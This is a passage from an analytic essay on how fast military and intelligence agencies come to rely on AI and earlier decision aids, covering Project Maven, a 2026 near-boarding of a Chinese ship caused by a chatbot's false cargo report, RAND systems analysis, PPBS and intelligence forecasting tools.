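The everyday uses the military publicizes are more modest. DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has built its own AI tools inside Maven since October 2025, and uses them to gather information on personnel, equipment and property. Its leaders say the tools reduce staff work and help the division meet its requirement to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours. The AI is only helping with inventory, though a commander who knows sooner which trucks work may well make a better plan.

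However, access is widening quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced a secure chatbot platform for its staff (CSET, *Military expert gives insight on Department of War's new AI tool*, 2025). The memo announcing Hegseth's strategy promised to give AI models to all three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*). The Army has also started adding Maven to its Command and General Staff College so that captains and majors can get used to it, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Some of those officers will command brigades and divisions in ten or fifteen years, and they will probably find it natural to ask a machine for a course of action. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets trusted machine advice more appropriately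 than civilians did.

Maven's history is only a rough guide to how quickly commanders will come to rely on AI advice about strategy. If Maven identifies a launcher, an officer can send a drone to check that it is really there, but there is no quick way to check a prediction that bombing a port will make the enemy negotiate. Trust in such predictions should therefore take longer to earn, though commanders who like Maven might trust them too early.

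### The CIA's plans

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts by drafting key judgments, editing for clarity, comparing drafts with the agency's professional standards and flagging trends. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to build these assistants into all of its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

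Accounts differ on how much people were involved in the first machine-written report. Semafor describes it as written with no human involvement, while Government Executive says only that the agency used AI to generate it, so a person may have chosen the question, checked the text and approved it. Neither account identifies the report's subject or its readers. The subject matters because a summary of foreign newspapers would show much less reliance on AI than an assessment of whether a government is about to fall.

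The number of projects doesn't measure reliance either, since 300 projects could include translation tools and abandoned trials. The plan to have AI draft key judgments matters more, because these are the conclusions at the top of an intelligence assessment and a busy reader may read nothing else. Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting a key judgment involves some of that thinking. An analyst under time pressure might correct the wording and keep the conclusion, which could then easily reach the President's Daily Brief.

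U.S. intelligence agencies have been slow to adopt generative AI. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) dates their first use to around 2019, and in 2024 they still thought of it as a "crazy, drunk friend". The first AI-generated report came about seven years after that first use. Much of the delay was probably justified, because the models of 2019 wrote fluent nonsense.

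### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. CNN reported the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst in the US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence reporting.

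*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) says it isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly commercial products "wearing lipstick".

The military planned to intercept the ship. According to CNN's story, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the report. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with finding the mistake, but CNN says other, unnamed officials caught it. CNN could not find out what the ship was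 carrying.

One source said the report "almost started a war", though China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest. Still, armed forces moved because of a chatbot's answer, which makes this a much clearer case of AI changing a decision than anything known about Trump or Lee. The chatbot wasn't strictly an AI advisor, because the analyst asked what the ship was carrying and not what to do about it, but the answer left commanders with an obvious next step.

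The commanders also seem not to have known they were relying on AI. They trusted an intelligence report, a kind of document that earned its reputation when human analysts wrote and sourced every line. Better training in when to doubt a chatbot wouldn't have helped much, because nobody had told them one was involved. A note at the top of the report saying that AI had identified the cargo might have prompted someone to check it before the aircraft took off.

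The claim also needed unusually careful checking because it was so improbable. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot correctly flags 99% of those ships and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 ships, it would flag about one that carries components and 100 that don't, so a flag would be right only about 1% of the time even though the chatbot classifies 99% of ships correctly. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would make the flag more likely to be right.

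The military has said little about the episode. A defense official said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The main known consequence is a demand for an investigation. Within days of CNN's story, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to the facts and to look for similar undisclosed failures. They also argued that no intelligence report should go out with AI-generated errors in it. That standard is impossible to meet, since human analysts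 make errors too, but the government could require somebody to trace every AI-generated claim to its source. CNN's sources said the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

### The school in Minab

The senators also asked about a strike at the start of the war that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* gives the death toll as 175 to 180, mostly girls aged 7 to 12, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites an estimate of 120 children.

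The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, identifies old data as the main cause. The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

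Whether AI contributed is much less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, gives a vaguer figure of hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when the US hit more than 1,000 targets. Neither figure shows that the software proposed the school. Even if it did, the same outdated entry could have misled a human planner working without AI.

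AI could still have made the error more likely by increasing the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though planners may have chosen and checked many of them in the months before the war. US forces can check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

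In a brief official reply, Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news. Both statements may be true, but a person who approves a target from a wrong database entry adds very little protection. The statements leave open the important questions of whether anyone looked at recent imagery of the building and how long they had to do it.

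### Did these errors slow adoption?

They apparently did not. By early April 2026, about five weeks after the school strike, the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a more secure place in the defense budget. The Maven directive also made AI-enabled decision-making central to CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and forces (CSET, *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026). Ellis announced the CIA's plans the same month.

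Some targeting experts concluded that the military needs more AI. They suggested software that compares target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. The idea is sensible and might have saved the school if the map was up to date. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents, according to The Decoder.

The speed of these decisions is weak evidence that errors don't matter to adoption. The Maven directive was probably in preparation before the strike, and the public didn't learn about the incident with the Chinese ship until September, months after it happened. Some officers may have quietly become more careful. But officials are under strong pressure to continue because they fear falling behind China, and secret errors can't change the minds of people who never hear about them. One of CNN's sources was less enthusiastic about the benefits,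 saying that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The commitment is nonbinding.

A promise to keep humans involved in every military decision would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because humans asked the question, circulated the report, planned the operation and sent the aircraft. The Arms Control Association similarly warns that AI could create false confidence in the information behind a nuclear launch decision, even if a leader keeps sole authority to make it.

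## How quickly did governments take up systems analysis?

The Pentagon made systems analysis routine about eight years after RAND, a research organization created for the US Air Force, finished its first widely influential study using the method. For most of that time, no defense secretary wanted it. Once one did, the change took about a year. The government then required US civilian agencies to adopt a budgeting system based on systems analysis, but dropped the requirement after six years.

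In systems analysis, analysts compare several ways of reaching a goal by cost and effectiveness, under more than one set of assumptions. Systems analysis is a closer precedent for AI advice on strategy than Maven is, because nobody could check its forecasts of how a nuclear war would go.

### Two ways to protect a bomber

Suppose an air force has 100 bombers, which cost $800 million to buy and run for five years. Planners expect 20 of them to survive a surprise attack. For another $200 million the air force could spread the bombers over more bases, and 50 would survive. For $400 million it could build concrete shelters instead, and 70 would survive. (All of these numbers are invented.)

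| Option | Total cost | Bombers that survive | Cost per surviving bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $800 million | 20 | $40 million |
| More bases | $1,000 million | 50 | $20 million |
| Shelters | $1,200 million | 70 | $17.1 million |

Shelters cost the most but are still the best value. If the air force instead spent the $400 million on 50 more unprotected bombers, and one in five survived an attack, it would have only 10 more bombers afterward, at $40 million each.

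The result depends heavily on the 70. If s is the number of bombers that survive in shelters, then shelters beat extra bases only when

1,200 / s < 20, so s > 60.

If enemy missiles became accurate enough that only 45 sheltered bombers survived, the cost per surviving bomber would rise to $26.7 million, and spreading the bombers out would be the better choice. A general who distrusts the analysis can therefore argue about whether shelters would save more than 60 bombers. Missile accuracy was a real issue in 1956, when RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* recommended shelters partly because missiles were inaccurate.

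Analysts in this tradition cared more about testing assumptions than about computing a single best answer, and they used very little advanced mathematics, according to a textbook passage in Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019). Alain Enthoven, an economist who later ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, joked that people learn the necessary theory as college sophomores but don't believe it until they have a PhD. A skeptical officer could redo the table above by hand, which nobody can do with a chatbot's forecast.

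### The bomber-basing study

RAND began developing systems analysis in the late 1940s. In 1950 a team there under Edwin Paxson recommended cheap turboprop bombers, but the Air Force wanted fast jets and rejected the idea.

The next big study began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Force's headquarters staff asked RAND about bomber bases. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, asked the team to speed up. The researchers finished the first phase in 1953 and, by RAND's account, briefed it extensively at headquarters and various commands. An Air Force committee wrote its own analysis of the findings that September. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), ran to 430 pages, but the Air Force already had a 32-page summary.

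The team compared three ways of getting bombers to the Soviet Union: basing them overseas, basing them in the United States and refueling them in the air, or basing them in the United States and refueling them on the ground at overseas bases. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) noted in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home.

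But a base close to its targets is also close to the enemy, so the overseas force could be destroyed on the ground. The RAND team judged that air refueling would cost so much that the Air Force would have to give up bombers to buy tankers, so the team recommended refueling on the ground overseas.

The Air Force accepted the warning but rejected the recommendation. According to Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a 2021 RAND history, Air Force leaders worried less about the cost of tankers because they expected the government to pay, which it did. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, also wanted to stop depending on foreign bases, and Soviet hydrogen bombs made the proposed refueling stops more vulnerable.

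This counts as reliance, because the study helped convince leaders that their existing system needed urgent change. The reliance also looks fairly well judged, since the analysts knew more than the generals about the danger to the bases but less about how much money the generals could get. Someone who counted only the recommendations that the Air Force followed would have judged the study a failure.

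Even so, protection came slowly. In June 1952, RAND had published *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal*, which estimated the cost of spreading out a wing of B-36 bombers. Four years later, Air Force secretary Donald Quarles told the Senate that a program to disperse bombers across US bases would be well under way in the coming fiscal year. RAND's 1956 follow-up still described the planned force as dangerously exposed and recommended about fifty measures, which would cost about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense.

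Senior officers also had war games as a decision aid, and these produced more comforting results. In some of them, a Soviet attack devastated the United States but left American bombers able to strike back. RAND's analysts objected that the people running the games had assumed enough warning, when a sensible enemy would choose tactics that reduced it.

Some of the advice was also going out of date before anyone had carried it out. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, February 1954) warned that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against long-range missiles, which the Soviet Union might have by the end of the decade. A client that took six years to follow the original advice would have bought defenses that did not protect against these missiles.

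### Why the Pentagon moved fast after 1961

Robert McNamara became defense secretary in January 1961 and made systems analysis central to how the Pentagon chose weapons. He hired Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, as comptroller, the official in charge of the budget. The first budget built on their new system went to Congress a year later.

Under the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, or PPBS, planners first set out what the forces had to be able to do. Programmers then grouped the forces by mission rather than by service and worked out their costs several years ahead. The next year of that program became the budget. The Navy's missile submarines now had to compete with the Air Force's missiles and bombers, since all three were meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The services also had to show the full cost of a weapon, whereas previously they could win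 approval with a small first payment.

McNamara sponsored systems analysis as General Kurilla later sponsored Maven. He used the analyses himself and made the services answer them. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* traces his legal power to do this to the Defense Reorganization Act of 1958, a program of changes that he inherited from President Eisenhower and whose potential he quickly saw. A service chief who thought the new system was nonsense still needed McNamara's approval to get a new aircraft into the budget.

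People trained in systems analysis were ready to run it. Enthoven joined RAND in 1956 and the Pentagon in 1960, took charge of systems analysis under Hitch in 1961, aged about 31, and became an assistant secretary in 1965 (Enthoven, 1968, *Oral History Transcript*). RAND had also started giving senior officers short courses on the method in the 1950s, according to the preface to its later volume of lectures, so some of the people the analysts dealt with could follow their arguments.

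The annual budget cycle also helped. The Air Force could study the basing report, act on part of it and move on, but a service that ignored McNamara's analysts in 1961 faced them again in 1962, with another year's money at stake. Repetition also gave both sides practice and justified the cost of a permanent staff.

These factors came together, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. The sponsor was probably the most important, because the budget was already annual and RAND had trained analysts before 1961, but neither had made the method routine.

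### Officers object, then hire their own analysts

Many officers hated systems analysis. Thomas White, a retired head of the Air Force, wrote in 1963 that he was deeply worried by the "tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual who had come to Washington. Officers objected partly because the analysts were young civilians, most of whom had never commanded anything, and they were overruling people who had fought in a world war. Officers also thought the analysts gave too much weight to whatever they could count.

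Systems analysis also raised worries about power. In October 1963, *Cost/Effectiveness*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, asked in its subtitle whether the method was a "tool or club". The magazine belongs to the Air Force Association, an independent nonprofit that supports the service. The article described RAND as an Air Force creation, set up to pioneer the procedure McNamara was now using. Some observers thought the Air Force was lucky that the secretary had adopted its ideas, but the service had also paid to train people who could now turn down its requests.

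The TFX, later called the F-111, was the critics' best example. McNamara wanted the Air Force and the Navy to share one aircraft design to save money. In a 1967 hearing quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022), Senator Henry Jackson told Enthoven that it was the largest single military purchase in US history, and that the key question was whether a common plane would meet both services' needs. The plane did not meet both, and the Navy's version was cancelled in 1968. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of Enthoven's later book, blames McNamara for letting the two services demand more than one aircraft could deliver.

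The fullest defense of systems analysis is Enthoven and Smith's 1971 book, *How Much Is Enough?* To the objection that analysts lacked military experience, they replied that no officer had fought a nuclear war either, so nobody's judgment about one rested on having seen it. They also argued that each military service has its own interests. A defense secretary who hears only from the services can't easily tell a military need from a wish for more aircraft, they wrote, and so needs analysts whose careers don't depend on any service.

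They also denied that analysis replaced judgment. They argued that it showed where people had used judgment, as long as analysts shared their assumptions and calculations with everyone involved so that opponents could trace each step and find the mistakes. This is a good answer to the charge that analysts hid behind numbers, but it is less convincing for things that nobody knew how to count.

The services took up the offer and hired analysts to argue back. The Navy opened its own systems analysis division in 1966 under Elmo Zumwalt, who became head of the Navy four years later. The Air Force had Glenn Kent, a general who did his own analysis. *Thinking About America's Defense* describes his study of whether the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defenses with a larger attack, for less money than the United States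 had spent on them. The finding helped move US policy toward protecting the forces that would strike back.

Not all of the work was that good. In a later critique written for RAND, a former member of its staff argued that when powerful groups compete for resources, management can turn into "guerrilla warfare", and the quality of the information suffers. An analyst paid to support one side can choose assumptions that favor it. In the bomber example, the shelter builders would assume that 70 bombers survive and their rivals would assume 45. Something similar happened in South Korea in October 2026, when both sides of the dispute over Cabinet meetings posted Gemini answers that supported their position.

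Still, rival analysts are better than a single group whose work nobody can check, because an outsider who sees both the 70 and the 45 at least knows which number to investigate.

### PPBS outside the Pentagon

On August 25, 1965, President Lyndon Johnson announced that civilian agencies would also use PPBS, calling it "very new and very revolutionary". PPBS soon reached most of the government, according to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019). Agencies had to submit program memoranda, multi-year financial plans and special studies with their budgets. In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget told them they no longer had to submit these documents.

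In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the Pentagon had started with unusual advantages, including years of earlier work at RAND and a small group of talented people who knew the subject. Civilian agencies had few such people and little research to draw on. They were told to analyze everything at once, and produced heaps of data that didn't help anyone make decisions.

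They also had harder comparisons to make. Bombers, submarines and missiles can all be compared by how many weapons survive an attack, but there is no such common measure for a vaccination campaign and a job-training scheme. An official choosing between the two would have to decide how many prevented cases of measles are worth one steady job. That is mostly a political question, and legislators are unlikely to let an analyst settle it for them.

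Allen Schick's *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) puts more of the blame on how the government introduced the system. It started everywhere at once, with little preparation and few good analysts. Above all, it never became part of how agencies prepared and defended their budgets. Analysts wrote their papers in a separate office from the budget staff, who went on working much as before.

Schick's account shows the difference between consulting analysis and relying on it. The agencies had the system and filled in the forms, but the analysis had little effect on how money was allocated. The account also suggests that an order from the top isn't enough, because a sponsor must also use the analysis himself. Johnson had far more power than McNamara and made his subordinates produce the analyses, but he didn't build his own decisions around them.

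In *On the Decline and Possible Fall of Ppbs*, Harlow (1973) concluded that the system's supporters had been naive about politics, and that it failed for exactly the reasons its early critics gave. He added that its productive parts did not need the overall framework. That seems right, because policy analysis continued after the system's paperwork ended. In *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, Radin describes how the early analysis units were meant to follow the Pentagon's model, sitting at the top of an agency and serving its senior executives. The field spread well beyond those units, both within agencies and outside government.

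### Did fast adoption lead to good decisions in Vietnam?

*Lessons Of Vietnam* (The Friday Times, 2022) retells a bitter joke from late in the Vietnam War, which the army officer Harry Summers recorded. In the joke, officials feed a Pentagon computer figures on population, industry, tanks, ships and aircraft, and ask when the United States will win. The computer immediately replies, "You won in 1964!"

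The joke's serious point is that people who trusted numbers left out the enemy's will to fight. McNamara's Pentagon did rely on numbers in Vietnam, and some of them were terrible. The best known was the body count, the number of enemy dead reported by units whose commanders looked better when it was high. It was a poor guide to whether the enemy could replace its losses.

In their defense, Enthoven and Smith argue that hardly anyone was doing systems analysis of the war. According to Time, their office's mainly technical role kept it out of the major decisions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, dismissed Enthoven's informal studies. The office's analysts also struggled to get accurate data through the chain of command, but they still wrote pilot studies that undermined the body count. In 1967 Enthoven's office told McNamara that the enemy largely controlled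 its own losses by choosing when to fight, so sending more American troops would do little to wear it down.

Enthoven and Smith were defending their own record, so their account deserves some suspicion, but the 1967 advice is documented, and it was good. The critics are right that the Pentagon trusted bad numbers, though Enthoven and Smith's analysts had challenged some of them. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the basing study, thought people would draw the wrong conclusions from the war anyway, and wrote in RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968) that its "lessons" might be the worst of its disasters.

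The budget is harder to excuse. Until 1968 the Pentagon assumed for budget purposes that the war would end by June, so its figures left out much of what the war would cost. PPBS was meant to show full costs years ahead, but its users gave it an assumption that made this impossible for the largest expense of the decade.

McNamara's department followed bad numbers without checking them enough, and it ignored better analysis from its own staff. People worry about both errors with AI advice. A leader's reliance on an advisor for one kind of decision, such as which missile to buy, is weak evidence that the leader will listen to the same advisor about a war.

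### How long was the lag?

The answer depends on which study counts as the first useful one. Paxson's in 1950 is a poor candidate, since the Air Force had fair reasons to reject it. The basing study is much better, and its findings were ready in 1953. The method became routine in the Pentagon in 1961, which gives

1961 − 1953 = 8 years.

Uptake took about 11 years if measured from the first basing paper in 1951 to the first program budget in January 1962, or 7 years if measured from the full report in 1954 to 1961.

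| Who was deciding, and about what | Useful advice available | Regular reliance | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, weapons and forces | 1953 | 1961 | About 8 years |
| Pentagon, how to fight in Vietnam | 1967 at the latest | Not under McNamara, who left in 1968 | Unknown |
| Civilian agencies, budgets | Varied by agency | Not by 1971 | Unknown |

About seven of the eight years passed before McNamara took office, and part of that time went into training a staff. A defense secretary who wanted systems analysis in 1953 would have found few people able to do it, because Enthoven was still a student and RAND had not yet begun its courses for officers. A leader who wants an AI advisor can skip much of that training, though someone still has to check the AI's answers.

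## Why did better forecasting tools spread slowly among intelligence agencies?

Since the 1980s, US intelligence agencies have tested at least three tools that seemed to forecast political events better than their usual reports did, but the forecasts rarely reached leaders. Robert McNamara sponsored systems analysis as defense secretary, but nobody of his rank demanded better forecasts. This lack of demand probably slowed the tools' spread more than doubts about their accuracy or analysts' fears for their own standing did.

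### Sherman Kent puts numbers on words

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian on the board that had approved the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for the CIA's in-house journal.

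No attack came, so a forecast of 80% would have had a Brier score of 0.64 and a forecast of 20% a score of 0.04. The same two words could have meant either the bad forecast or the very good one, so nobody could grade the estimate afterward.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a table that gave each phrase a meaning:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
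| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

They had started with 11 phrases but decided their evidence was too poor for such fine distinctions. The shorter table has gaps, so an analyst who thought an attack had a 15% chance would find no phrase for it.

Some of Kent's colleagues pinned the chart to their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his most serious opponents "poets". One of them thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that loose phrases such as "may well" were useful. The complaint about precision is weak, since "probable" covers anything from 63% to 87%. The poets' better argument was that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent said he deplored this but admitted it was true. He also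 had trouble with his superiors, because no drafter would tell the director of the CIA that his handwritten revision broke the rules.

Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supported Kent's complaint about vague words. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant, but much disagreement about other terms.

The Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 showed how much a vague word could matter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair" chance of success, by which General David Gray, who worked on their review, meant odds of roughly three to one against. *Value of Precision* (2017) cites an account that Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. Given a figure, President Kennedy might still have gone ahead, but he would have known what his advisers thought.

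According to *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of the CIA office that Kent led, the office's estimates were often wrong. Using numbers doesn't make forecasts accurate, but it lets people measure how often they are wrong and by how much.

Foster left early, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and tried to win people over one at a time. A later CIA note on Kent's article says his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail". They eventually succeeded in part. A 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program included a guide to its probability words, and in January 2015, 51 years after Kent's article, an official directive gave the agencies a common scale with percentages. The directive only settled what analysts' words should mean, and a president could still ignore the odds.

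### A model of political bargaining

In the 1980s the CIA began using Policon, a computer model based on the work of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. The agency's own version was called FACTIONS. Both forecast how a political dispute would end, based on what outcome each player wanted, how much influence it had, and how much it cared.

Suppose a government is deciding how much to cut fuel subsidies. The CIA's country experts might supply these (invented) numbers, and multiplying influence by interest gives each player's weight:

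| Player | Cut it wants | Influence | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | 0% | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Army | 30% | 80 | 0.3 | 24 |
| President | 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Finance ministry | 80% | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |

The total weight is 178, so a winning coalition needs more than 89. The unions and the army have only 74 together, but adding the president brings them to 124. This puts the president in the middle, so a simple version of the model would forecast a 50% cut. If rising fuel prices increased the army's interest to 0.8, its weight would be 64. The unions and the army would then have a majority, with 114 out of 218, and the forecast would fall to 30%.

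The full model also simulated bargaining. In each round, each player calculated whether it would gain by pressing another to change position, and weaker players made concessions. This repeated until no player expected to gain from another round. The model then forecast the final policy and who would concede to whom. An American diplomat could use this to decide whom to lobby.

*Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) reports that Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, tested one such forecasting model more than 1,200 times and found it accurate 90% of the time. Feder also found that such models hit the "bull's eye" twice as often as the analysts who had supplied the data. In *The New Nostradamus*, a profile of Bueno de Mesquita, Feder says the CIA made the forecasts before the events happened, so nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the results.

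The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. If governments left their policies roughly unchanged in nine cases out of ten, someone who always predicted no change would also be right 90% of the time. Feder himself wrote that conventional analyses were often right too.

The bull's-eye comparison is better evidence, because the model and the analysts had much the same information. But an analyst who wrote that the government would "probably make some cuts" could never hit a bull's-eye on a scale from 0 to 100, so some of the model's advantage may have come from giving a number. The forecasts are also secret, so outsiders can't rescore them, and the two people who vouch for them are the model's inventor and a CIA officer who promoted its use.

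Public tests, including a study of 21 European Community decisions, give the model some support. But Thomson and colleagues compared several models on European Union decisions in a 2006 book and found that a simple weighted average of the players' positions did about as well as more elaborate bargaining models. In the subsidy example, this average would be a cut of about 42%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making experts write down what each player wanted and how strongly.

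Feder thought the agencies should use such models far more. He said they were little used because analysts saw mathematics as a job for methodologists, separate from their own work on a country. This is a different problem from distrust, since an analyst could believe the 90% figure and still think somebody else should run the model.

### A market that lasted one day in public

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a government falls by June implies a probability of about 30%. Someone who thinks the probability is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

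In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on developments in the Middle East. The planned contracts mostly concerned topics such as political stability and economic growth, but the project's website also gave the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example. On July 28 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project as government-run betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office behind it, resigned the following month.

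Critics also worried that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks. This objection was weak, because the planned bets were small and a terrorist with inside knowledge could make far more on the stock market. The moral objection was much stronger politically, and proof that the market was accurate would not have answered it. The market closed before anyone had traded, so its accuracy was never tested. But other officials learned from the episode that they could lose their jobs for backing a forecasting tool.

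### The forecasting tournament

The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, had more success with a tournament. From 2011 to 2015 it asked research teams for probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date, and scored the answers. IARPA chose five teams from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*.

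The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The project recruited roughly 3,000 amateurs through email lists, social media and its website, according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015). In the second year, it put the most accurate 2%, whom it called "superforecasters", into teams.

The project taught people to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened before. It gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. The last step can be reasonable when forecasters have different information. If ten such forecasters each put an event at 70%, their combined evidence may justify 85%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) credit the gains to better forecasters, psychological interventions, improved algorithms and finer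 probability scales.

IARPA wanted teams to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) says that the Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. If the control group's Brier score were 0.20, a score 60% better would be 0.08.

The book also gives first-year Brier scores of 0.25 for the future superforecasters and 0.37 for everyone else, using an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions, they would be about 0.125 and 0.185. Luck helps anyone who finishes in the top 2%, but the superforecasters' lead grew in later years, so most of that lead was probably due to skill.

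The most famous claim about the tournament is that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. The columnist David Ignatius reported this in The Washington Post in November 2013. People often support the claim with an unpublished 2015 paper by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project's forecasts with those of the intelligence agencies' internal market on 139 questions.

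That paper is poor support. Tim Oliver points out in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that its data run to May 2014, six months after the column appeared, and that it tested thousands of ordinary forecasters along with a few dozen superforecasters. The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project's best algorithm beat the analysts' prediction market, but the project's own market only did about as well as theirs, so much of the advantage came from the algorithm. It is still impressive that amateurs without secret information did about as well as people who had it.

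Analysts may also forecast better than the tournament's reputation suggests. A study described in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, found that strategic analysts forecast well and were, if anything, underconfident, especially when a forecast mattered more to policymakers. The researchers thought pressure to get important calls right had made the analysts cautious.

### The agencies' own market

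The internal market in that comparison was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified network in 2010. It used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*.

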